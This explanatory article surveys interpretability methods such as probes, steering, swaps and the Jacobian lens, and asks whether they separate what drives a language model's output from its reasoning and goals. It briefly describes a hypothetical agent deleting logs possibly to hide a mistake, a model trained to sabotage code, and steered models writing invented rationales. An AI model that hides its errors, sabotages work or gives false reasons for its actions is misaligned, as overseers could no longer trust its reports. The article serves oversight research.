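# Can interpretability tell what drives a language model's output apart from its reasoning and goals?

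## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a trained neural network computes internally. Much of the field now works on large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text one piece at a time. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers specify the process by which such a model learns, but not what it learns. Researchers therefore have to discover its internal workings by experiment. One of the harder problems is to distinguish the internal state that causes an output from what the model is reasoning about, and from the goal that the reasoning serves.

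A small case shows the difficulty. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8". The word "spider" appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer. A person would probably get there in two steps, from webs to spider and from spider to eight, and Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who report the case in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that the model does something similar. That claim bundles together three questions:

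1. Is "spider" present? Do the model's internal numbers carry the information that the animal is a spider?
2. Does it drive the answer? If someone changed that information and left everything else alone, would the model stop answering "8"?
3. What does the model use it for?

A correct answer alone does not show even that the idea of a spider was present in the model. Webs, legs and the number eight may have appeared together so often in training that the model can answer without it. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) examines this problem with prompts such as one asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess a likely host country without considering the actress, so a fair test has to exclude such prompts.

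A model can also represent something internally without using it to produce its output. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They first checked whether the prompt raised the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder, the unnamed link (or "bridge entity") between the question and its answer. They then checked whether raising that recall made the model draw more on what it knew about Stevie Wonder's mother. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first step and only moderate for the second, and larger models did better on the first step but not on the second. Those models are now old. In the newer spider experiment, the internal representation did affect the answer, which changed to "6" when Gurnee and colleagues replaced the internal "spider" with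 "ant".

Even that result leaves the question of use partly open. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, sets three requirements for claiming to have found a concept inside a model: a way to identify it, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the same representation serves different contexts and operations. Evidence of reuse comes close to showing that the model uses the representation, but it does not show what for. If ten different operations can read "spider", an observer still does not know which of them read it this time, or for what purpose.

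### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Claude's vocabulary, for instance, breaks "crookedly" into pieces that include "ook" and "edly". For every token position the model keeps a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, which at the start encodes little more than which token stands there. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (34 of them in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google). Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Its attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and then its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that works on each position separately, transforms what it finds there. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write this as

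hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (what attention adds) + (what the MLP adds)

where hₗ is the vector after layer l. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have written to it so far. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, the model picks its next token on the basis of those scores, and the whole procedure runs again with the new token added to the text.

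An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one token position. In the spider case, looking for "spider" means searching the activations, mostly those of the residual stream, at the positions and layers between the prompt and the "8".

Researchers looked for single units, meaning individual numbers in the vector, that each stood for one concept, such as spiders or Spanish. They found some, but many units respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. So researchers began looking for directions, which are particular patterns across all the numbers at once. If v is the direction for "spider", then the further an activation h extends along v, the more strongly "spider" is active in it. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that someone can identify across different contexts, whether or not people have a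 word for it. They also caution that finding a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests does not show that this is the only way the model represents refusal. Other structures that researchers haven't found, some of which may not be directions, may also contribute.

A model can keep intermediate steps in its activations, or it can write them down. The reasoning it writes out before its answer is its chain of thought. Each written token becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that writes out its reasoning can carry out many more steps in sequence than one pass through the layers allows. In the spider case, the model writes no reasoning and does the whole computation in the pass that produces "8", so the transcript contains only the question and that digit. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, makes the same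 distinction between text that a model writes to itself and concepts active in it silently.

### Reading activations and changing them

A readout is any procedure that turns an activation into a label, a score or words. The most common is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from activations while the model stays frozen. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) used probes on questions with four chained facts, training a separate one to recover the unnamed entity at each link. When a probe succeeds on examples it has not seen, the information is present in the activations, but this doesn't show that any later layer uses it. To test that, the same paper used an intervention that disturbed one intermediate entity while leaving the others unchanged.

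The *J-Space* article found a representation in a model but did not test whether it drove the output. It gave Gemma-3-4B the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" and applied the Jacobian lens, a readout that ranks words by how much an activation tends to raise the chance of the model saying them. "Spiders" ranked first at layers 22 to 24, and then words such as "legs" and "claws" took over. It looks very much as if the model identified the animal and then moved on to its anatomy, but the article only read Gemma's activations and did not alter them. A readout alone cannot rule out that a representation merely reflects a decision made elsewhere. Anthropic compares such a representation to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

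To rule it out, researchers change the activation partway through the model's computation and then run the remaining layers. Three such changes appear repeatedly in the literature.

Steering adds a direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation either removes the part of h that lies along v or disables a whole component of the model, and the experimenter then looks at what the model can no longer do.

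A swap exchanges the strengths of two concepts in an activation h and leaves the rest of h unchanged. If h has strength 5 along "spider" and 1 along "ant", the swap gives it strength 1 along "spider" and 5 along "ant". Gurnee and colleagues write V for the pair of directions and c for the pair of strengths, and set the new activation to h + V(σ(c) − c), where σ exchanges the two entries of c. They compute the strengths jointly, using the pseudoinverse of V, because the two directions may overlap.

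A swap is useful because it makes a specific prediction. Ablating "spider" might spoil the answer simply because the model works less well with part of its activation missing, and heavy steering can also do damage. Damage is a harder explanation to defend when swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant. However, even a swap holds the rest of the activation fixed only at the point where the experimenter intervenes. Everything downstream responds to the swap, as it must for the answer to change.

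### Proximal drivers and deliberate content

Two working terms help keep the three questions apart. A proximal driver is an internal state that, if changed while everything else is held fixed, changes the model's present or next outputs. Deliberate content is what the model has available to report and to use in multi-step reasoning, including the goal that the reasoning serves. Neither term is standard in the field, and each is only as good as the measurement behind it. An intervention that changes the output identifies a driver. A concept shows evidence of being deliberate content if it appears in the model's answer when someone asks about it, or if changing it redirects a conclusion that depends on it. Goals are by far the hardest part of the definition of deliberate content to measure.

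The terms can overlap. In the opening case, "spider" appears to fit both, since it supplies a step in the reasoning and changing it changes the answer.

Both terms draw on older distinctions from the study of the human mind. Psychologists contrast automatic processing with controlled processing. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache give face perception, sentence parsing and maintaining posture as examples of automatic processing. Only a small part of what the brain processes at any moment becomes available for a person to talk about, keep in mind and combine with other thoughts.

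Philosophers call that availability access consciousness. In 1995 Ned Block called a mental state access conscious when it is "broadcast for free use in reasoning and for direct 'rational' control of action", including speech. He separated this from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in the state. Access consciousness is a purely functional notion that concerns what a system can do with a piece of information, so a researcher can test for it in a machine without first deciding whether the machine feels anything. Whether the two always go together in humans is disputed, as Butlin and colleagues explain in the same set of responses. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on experience in models. "Deliberate content" combines the functional notion with the goal and also implies nothing about experience.

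"Proximal driver" has no exact counterpart in these older pairs. It names a causal role that a state can play in either an automatic or a controlled process.

A state could therefore drive output without being available for report. Dehaene and Naccache cite an example from human vision, where some illusions change what people see and say they see without necessarily changing how they move their hands. In language models, the clearest parallel is line length. A model that continues a passage with fixed-width lines has to break each line at about the right column, so it must track the number of characters. Gurnee and colleagues did not find the count among the words their readout produced during this task, and swapping the readout's number directions did not move the line break. When they asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed the answer.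 The model could therefore report the information, but its reports did not draw on the particular state that governed the line breaks. For this reason, it is safer to apply both terms to a state during a given task than to a piece of information in general.

A concept can also be active without driving the output. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top word in the readout across a range of layers, accompanied by words like "thinking" and "imagery". In the last few layers the readout switched to "edly", the next piece of the word, and the model copied the sentence unchanged. Target concepts almost never appeared in trials of this type without such an instruction, so the instruction had made the concept active. The concept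 might well have become a driver a moment later if someone had asked the model what it was concentrating on.

### Causes and motives

The distinction matters most when someone is investigating why a model did something it should not have done. Suppose a coding agent, a model that can run commands on a computer, deletes a set of log files. An investigator finds an active direction for "logs", ablates it, and the deletion no longer happens. The investigator has found a proximal driver through a proper intervention, but the agent might have deleted the files to free up disk space or to hide an earlier mistake, and "logs" would have been active and necessary in either case. In his response to the Anthropic paper, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, uses the term "model forensics" for investigating whether the reason for a strange action was misaligned or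 benign. He also separates methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms. In this example, the investigator has found one of the variables but not the algorithm that used it.

Barez and colleagues describe the same sequence for deception. A probe may flag deceptive reasoning, but researchers must then intervene on the model to check that the flag is not a false alarm. If the flag is correct, explaining why the model deceives takes further analysis. Researchers also can't judge a model's motive from how sinister a word in a readout sounds. According to Anthropic, "fake" appeared in its readouts both when Claude read search results doctored to manipulate it and at the start of ordinary coding answers from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code.

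## Probes, steering and whether a readable state drives the answer

A probe's score measures only how well the activations separate the cases that the researcher has labelled. Studies usually report this score as an AUC (or AUROC). If a probe predicts whether the model will answer "yes" or "no", the AUC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random question the model answers "yes" than to a random question it answers "no". An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

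Confounding is one reason a probe's high score can mislead. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) considers a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer might encode a different concept that influences both those activations and the refusal. For example, the probed layer might register violent vocabulary while the refusal is produced by another process. The probe would then predict refusals well, but changing what it reads would not change whether the model refuses.

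A probe can also appear to work by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it images of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. Anyone who searches thousands of activation values across dozens of layers runs a similar risk. Testing the probe on new examples reduces this risk, and so does running the same probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. But a confounded signal is real and will predict new examples too, so ruling out confounding requires an intervention rather than either of these checks.

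### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues classify interpretability claims with a ladder of three rungs that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal questions. They illustrate it with refusal:

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
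| Intervention | Does replacing the activation change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, which change would have made the model refuse? | On this run, that change would have caused a refusal | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

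Let h be the activation and y the model's response. A probe tests whether p(y | h) differs from p(y), that is, whether knowing the activation improves a guess about the response. An intervention measures p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" means that the experimenter has set the activation to h̃ rather than observed it. Setting the activation breaks its link with the earlier computation that would normally produce it. The violent vocabulary no longer determines h, so it cannot account for a change in refusals that follows the change in h.

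The counterfactual rung concerns a single case. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable in current practice. An experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, but a counterfactual also needs an account of what stays fixed when that activation changes. The steering experiments below mostly report averages over many prompts, so they belong on the intervention rung.

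Even a successful intervention may reveal little about how the model normally works. Changing one component can shift the output even if other components could have done the same job and the model would have given its original answer without that component. Joshi and colleagues therefore call an effective steering direction a "control handle". Before calling it the model's own variable for honesty, say, they would want evidence that it transfers to other kinds of prompt, that it affects little besides honesty, and ideally that it combines predictably with the rest of the computation. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method allowed. That count depends on how strictly one reads verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely.

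### Answers that are readable before the reasoning begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, combined a probe with steering to find out whether a model has already settled on its answer when it starts to write its reasoning. They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, all released in 2024, and four yes-or-no tasks. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers took the activation at the final colon, before the model had written anything. At each layer they averaged the activations for training questions that the model ended up answering "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

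w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

A new question's score is the cosine similarity between its activation and w, which measures how closely their directions match. The researchers shuffled which of options A and B meant "yes", so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

They also tested whether the models needed their reasoning. They took questions a model had answered correctly, replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis or a version containing a mistake, and counted how often the answer changed. The ranges span the five models.

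| Task | Probe AUC before reasoning | Answer changed, reasoning removed | Answer changed, mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sports statements | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning improved accuracy most, as one would expect if the models worked out many of those answers as they wrote. On anachronisms, the probes were nearly perfect and the models mostly did not need their reasoning. But inserting a mistake into that reasoning still overturned more than half of the answers in every model, so what the probes found was not a final decision.

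For Gemma 2 9B on sports statements, the probe predicted the answer in advance with an AUC of 0.956, yet removing the reasoning changed 52% of the answers. This fits awkwardly with the idea that the model had already settled on an answer. Perhaps the activations already held the information needed for the answer, but the model had not yet combined it.

To test whether w had any effect, Cox and colleagues added αw to the activations at every token the model generated, pushing correct "yes" answers towards "no" and correct "no" answers towards "yes". For comparison, they added random directions of the same length, perpendicular to w. Steering along w was more effective in every model and task. The random directions also flipped answers, but their effect generally levelled off around 50%, the rate expected if the disturbance had left the model guessing. An earlier probe-and-steer experiment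 on Gemma 2 9B alone also flipped answers, but did not include this comparison.

Cox and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5-mini, examine the reasoning that led to the flipped answers. In a random sample of 200, 47 cases were confabulations, in which false premises support the new answer. For example, one model steered towards "yes" declared that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Another 40 were non-entailments, in which the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. A different model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on the stand and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. The most common result, with 108 cases, was reasoning with false premises and a conclusion that did not follow even from them, and its share grew with the strength of the steering.

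### Tool calls and the reasons given for them

Those five models had no special training in long reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two models with such training, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They looked at the decision whether to make a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function such as a web search. They used two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, which include requests that none of the available tools can meet.

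Just before the first token of reasoning, the best probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the AUC fell, but it was close to 1 again by the end. The early prediction agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning in more than 80% of cases. In some of the remaining cases, reasoning may have changed the decision.

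For steering, Esakkiraja and colleagues again used a difference of averages, this time between cases where the model called a tool and cases where it didn't. They put the share of decisions that flipped at between 7 and 79%, depending on model and benchmark. At the strongest steering, with 100 examples in each cell, the results were:

| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
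|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions. The tool-call direction therefore has a specific effect, though the strength of that effect varies widely, and on one benchmark it mostly failed to change GLM-Z1-9B's decisions.

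When steering flipped a decision, the written reasoning usually changed to fit the new one. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only available function set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it could not play songs. With steering, it produced reasoning that led to calling the volume function with a setting of 100. In another case, the model was about to look up a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the probe gave that call a probability of 0.9992. When steered away from the call, the model wrote at length about whether it also needed to know the state, then asked the user for more details.

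Two other models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified such changes. Their classifications matched for 58 tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. Of these, 53 rested on invented facts, parameter values or user intentions. In the other five, Qwen3-4B acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds. The two classifications also matched for 27 calls that steering suppressed in the same model on the same benchmark, and in 18 of these the main change was prolonged hesitation. Both classifying models were told which response the researchers had steered and in which direction, which could have influenced their classifications.

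In these runs the researchers know why the decision changed, because they steered it, yet the model gives other grounds in its written reasoning. A model can evidently write plausible grounds for a decision that has a different cause, though these runs don't show how often it does so without steering. Steering might also alter what the model recalls. A push towards "plausible" might disturb its information about Messi, and the reasoning would then accurately reflect a corrupted belief. The non-entailment cases are harder to explain that way, since their premises remained true. But Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens of the final answer, and they accept that part of the effect may have come from pushing the model directly towards one answer at that point.

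The strongest steering in the tool-call experiment had less effect when Esakkiraja and colleagues switched off Qwen3-4B's reasoning. On When2Call, it induced tool calls in 29% of cases instead of 62%, and suppressed them in 18% instead of 49%. Either the steering worked partly through the reasoning, or the longer output with reasoning gave it more tokens to act on.

### Readable states that steering failed to control

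Other experiments have found states that can be read clearly from a model's activations but give almost no control over its output. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people take more risk after a loss that is still open ("on paper") than after one they have settled. They gave Gemma 3 4B descriptions of open and settled outcomes and used 756 matched pairs to compute the direction between the two in the model's activations. At layer 18, this direction also separated open from settled outcomes in new prompts.

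The direction's apparent ability to predict behaviour came from confounding differences between the prompts. An increase of one standard deviation along the direction was associated with a wager 84 Swiss francs higher, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. When Walsh and Barkett controlled for the subject of the prompt, the amounts involved and similar features, the difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant.

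The steering results also suggest that the direction did not control risk-taking. Adding it at four strengths raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, but subtracting it, which should have had the opposite effect, raised the average by 12 francs. The median change was zero in every case.

Walsh and Barkett also asked the model to label each outcome as realized or on paper, a judgement that the direction should affect if it affects anything. Steering raised the share of "realized" labels only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and accuracy stayed close to chance. Because steering barely changed how the model classified outcomes, its failure to change the wager is weak evidence that the classification plays no part in wagers. Steering also disrupted the format of many replies, and some no longer contained the two numbers the researchers had asked for.

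Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, examined a longer chain from information to action. Their agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, moved around a small grid, written out as text, in which it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Probes estimated what the model's activations encoded about its position, the key and the door. From the agent's choices the researchers inferred how much value it placed on each state. The belief-action gap is the value it gave up by not taking the best action under its decoded belief:

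R = max over a′ of E[g(s after a′)] − E[g(s after a)]

Here a is the action taken, g is the inferred value of a state, and E is an average over the states that the decoded belief allows. The gap averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced an immediate move and 0.268 after reasoning. The decoded position became less precise over the same interval, so a more precise representation of the grid does not explain the smaller gap. In three illustrative failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway.

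The researchers then tried to change the model's action by intervening on its activations. A probe on the last 12 tokens of reasoning predicted how decided the model was among its four possible moves, with a rank correlation of 0.771. Reasoning length alone gave 0.644, so part of the probe's accuracy didn't require access to activations. More importantly, the probe measured how firmly the model favoured some move, while the interventions tried to change which move it favoured. The 0.771 correlation therefore doesn't show that the particular move could be read from the activations at those tokens.

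Steering towards a chosen move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction of the same size. Replacing a small part of the activation with the corresponding part from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing the whole 12-token state changed the action in 25.0% of pairs and produced the other decision's action in 20.8%. About five in six of the changes were therefore to the intended move, compared with one in three if they had been spread evenly over the three alternatives. As a control, an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the action in only 5.8% of cases and produced the target in 1.0%. The complete state evidently carried some information about which move to make, though not in the single direction or the small subspaces that the researchers tested.

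Okcu and colleagues warn against concluding that the state has no causal role. They tested only certain layers, directions and subspaces, and they know of no direction that reliably steers this model, gpt-oss-20b, which they could have used to validate their method. Steering failures in this model may reflect the limits of the technique as much as the model itself. Cox and colleagues also tried steering gpt-oss-20b, and the effect was negligible even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the model out of their steering tests because they said its mixture-of-experts architecture, which sends each token through only some of the network's components, calls for a different technique.

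### Written steps that change the answer

Editing text changed the model's preferred action in the same grid world where editing activations had failed. Okcu and colleagues gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another. On average, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that belonged with the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original action. In a second test, they added one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. This switched the preferred action every time when the model had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

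The model's preference also formed during the reasoning. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced a choice, the action the model would eventually take had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred action stopped changing at a median of about halfway through. Where the researchers could also find a sentence stating the decision, the preference had nearly always settled before it, by a median of 523 tokens. A decision can therefore come well before the text states it and still depend on earlier reasoning.

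Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the influence of individual sentences. At a given sentence S, they had a reasoning model continue 100 times with S in place and 100 times from the point just before it. Among the second group they kept the runs in which the replacement sentence T differed in meaning from S, and compared the final answers:

importance of S = D_KL[ p(answer | T instead of S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

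D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions of answers are the same and grows as they differ. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step scored higher than calculations. Calculations shifted the answer most in a simpler test, in which the researchers cut the reasoning short and demanded an answer at once. A calculation may supply the number the answer needs, but if an earlier plan had already made that calculation inevitable, the answer could have changed at the plan rather than at the calculation.

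The main analysis covered 20 pieces of reasoning by one model, on mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75% of the time. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, used five models and many more problems, and kept only problems that a model usually got wrong without reasoning. They took the shortest opening stretch of reasoning that led to the right answer and removed steps from it for as long as the model still answered correctly. With their best method, 18 to 31% of the steps were enough on average. A probe could distinguish the important steps from the removable ones with at least 80% accuracy before the model had written the steps that followed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading only the text, reached no more than 60%. The removals show that the remaining steps were enough to produce the answer. The probe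 result is an association and does not show that the models use this information about importance.

These findings are compatible with those on early answers, because the researchers chose different problems. Bogdan and colleagues chose questions whose outcome was uncertain, and Nikankin and colleagues chose questions that needed reasoning. Cox and colleagues' probes worked best on problems the models could mostly solve without reasoning. How early a decision becomes readable seems to depend heavily on how much work the task requires.

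### Steering outside the model's normal range

A sceptic can object that steering creates activations that never occur in ordinary use, and that the resulting behaviour says little about the unmodified model. The formulas give the objection some force. Adding αw to the average "no" activation gives

μ(no) + α(μ(yes) − μ(no))

At α = 1, this lands exactly on the average "yes" activation. Cox and colleagues' weakest steering used α = 2, and the Messi example used α = 8, which overshoots the average "yes" by seven times the distance between the two groups. Esakkiraja and colleagues used the same form of formula with values from 4 upwards. The comparison is only approximate, because both teams took the averages just before the reasoning but also steered later tokens. Still, few natural activations are likely to lie that far out, and Cox and colleagues could not parse a growing share of the replies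 at high strengths.

Random control directions of equal length are also foreign to the model, but they flipped fewer answers, and the unrelated true-or-false direction flipped no tool calls. The flips therefore depended on the direction and not just on the size of the disturbance. But such controls cannot show how much the direction matters at its ordinary strength, because an exaggerated signal might affect the answer through a mechanism that the normal signal doesn't.

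Transplanting a whole state partly avoids the problem, because the model did produce the transplanted activations, though in another context. Swaps also disturb the activation less than adding a multiple of a direction does, because they reuse strengths already present in it. Cox and colleagues suggest improving the early-answer experiments by stopping the steering before the model states its answer. If the answers still flipped, the effect would have to pass through the reasoning or activations left over from it.

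### What the direction leaves out

When a probe and steering both succeed, a researcher can tell which decision the model will probably make and has a direction that can shift it. The state along that direction counts as a proximal driver under the conditions tested. These results don't show the grounds for the decision, and the way researchers construct such directions tends to remove information about those grounds.

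Cox and colleagues converted their directions into scores for words to see what the directions meant. Much of the output was noise, but several models' word lists included "impossible" for anachronisms, and "unacceptable" and "inappropriate" for social acceptability. The researchers conclude that the probe probably found general concepts that settle the answer in context, rather than a dedicated record of the answer. For example, one test sentence has a soldier speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A direction for "impossible" could help predict and alter the model's verdict on that sentence without containing anything about telephones or the Second World War.

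Averaging over every question with the same answer cancels most of what is particular to each question and keeps what they share. The tool-call direction likewise averages over everything users wanted from the tools. A search that serves the user's request and one that serves some other goal would both add to the same average.

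## The Jacobian lens and what its averaging leaves out

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also depends on an average, but its designers wanted the average to discard what is specific to each prompt. It needs no labelled examples. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compute one matrix for each layer of a model. The matrix estimates how any activation at that layer affects the words the model might output. To inspect an activation, a researcher multiplies it by the matrix and converts the result into a ranked list of words.

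### From an activation to a list of words

Suppose a researcher adds a very small vector δ to the activation at layer l and token position t. The remaining layers pass the change on to the final residual stream, both at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. If δ is small enough, the change at a position t′ is approximately a matrix multiplied by δ. That matrix is the Jacobian:

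∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)

Here hₗ(t) is the activation at layer l and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final residual stream at position t′. If an activation has d numbers, the Jacobian has d rows and d columns. Each entry is the rate at which one number in h_final(t′) changes with one number in hₗ(t).

Gurnee and colleagues then average these matrices:

Jₗ = E[ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t) ]

E stands for the average over starting positions t, over every position t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the general text on which models are first trained. The result is a fixed matrix for layer l. To read an activation hₗ, they compute

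lens(hₗ) = softmax( W_U · norm( Jₗ hₗ ) )

Multiplying by Jₗ converts the activation into the final layer's format. The function norm applies the rescaling that the model uses there, and W_U, the unembedding matrix, turns the result into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, without changing their order. Each row of the product W_U Jₗ is the direction at layer l for one token. These rows, called the J-lens vectors, supplied the directions for the spider-to-ant swap.

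The implementation differs slightly from the formula. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier. Each prompt is 128 tokens long. Their pseudocode sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. If the average weights every pair of positions equally, this changes Jₗ only by a constant factor, which the rescaling removes.

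Later positions matter because models retrieve information before it is relevant to the next word. Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model already retrieves "basketball" and other facts such as "Chicago", before the text mentions sport. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but could plausibly appear later, so a lens that counted only effects on the next word could easily miss it.

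### What the average removes

A Jacobian computed on one prompt reflects both the model's general disposition to say a concept and how the model uses that concept in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across prompts to isolate the general disposition.

Suppose, for example, that a layer has a "spider" direction, and a researcher measures how much one unit of it raises the scores of three words in three prompts. The numbers are made up, and the example ignores the rescaling step.

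| Invented prompt | Effect on "spider" | Effect on "8" | Effect on "flies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many legs does the web-spinning animal have? | +2 | +3 | 0 |
| What does the web-spinning animal eat? | +2 | 0 | +3 |
| A story set in an attic full of webs | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +2 | +1 | +1 |

In the leg-counting prompt, the direction raises "8" more than any other word. On average it raises "spider" most, so "spider" is a sensible label, but the lens gives that label whether the model is counting legs, choosing a diet or telling a story. The average of 1 for "8" would also be the same if the direction raised "8" by 1 in every prompt. If only one prompt in a thousand involved counting legs, the average would fall to 0.003.

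The average loses the link from "spider" to "8". A real readout may still include "8", because the model computes the answer and writes it into the residual stream. The researcher would then see "spider" at some layers and "8" at later ones, but the lens would give no evidence that one led to the other. A swap can provide that evidence because it runs the model's actual remaining layers on that prompt.

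The small leftover effect on "8" raises the possibility that swapping the animals inserts the new answer directly. This could happen if the "spider" direction overlaps with the lens's direction for "8", and "ant" overlaps with "6". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing swaps of the intermediate concept, such as the animal, with swaps of the answer at different depths. If swapping the intermediate concept worked only through this overlap, both kinds of swap should start working at the same layers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier, which makes that explanation unlikely for these prompts as a group.

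It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from averaging over many prompts. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, a lens built from ten prompts did better than the older lenses described below, and Nanda thinks even one prompt gives a respectable result. But a single prompt of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of positions to average over, so much of the context-specific use may cancel within one prompt.

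The lens gives better evidence of causation than an ordinary probe because it measures the effects of changes rather than correlations. But it averages the effects of tiny changes over other text, so a researcher still has to intervene on the prompt in question to find out what causes the output there.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Two older techniques produce the same kind of word list. The logit lens leaves out Jₗ and applies the final rescaling and W_U directly to an intermediate activation, as if the remaining layers changed nothing. This approximation is reasonable near the end of a model, but earlier layers store information in a different format, and there the logit lens often returns unrelated words or fragments.

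*J-Space* applied both lenses to Gemma-3-4B, using the paper's prompt about the animal that spins webs. In the lower layers the paper examined, the logit lens gave continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first from layer 22. Both lenses showed the intermediate concept, but the J-lens showed it at an earlier layer.

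The tuned lens also uses a separate map for each layer, made up of a matrix and a constant vector called a bias. Its developers train each map to make the readout match the model's final prediction of the next word. This training rewards the map for using any clue in the activation that helps predict the output, and penalises it for ranking an intermediate concept first if the model is not about to say it. The tuned lens therefore tends to show the output early and miss intermediate concepts. On a question that Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" by way of "Mars", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, on a scale where 100 is the end of the model.

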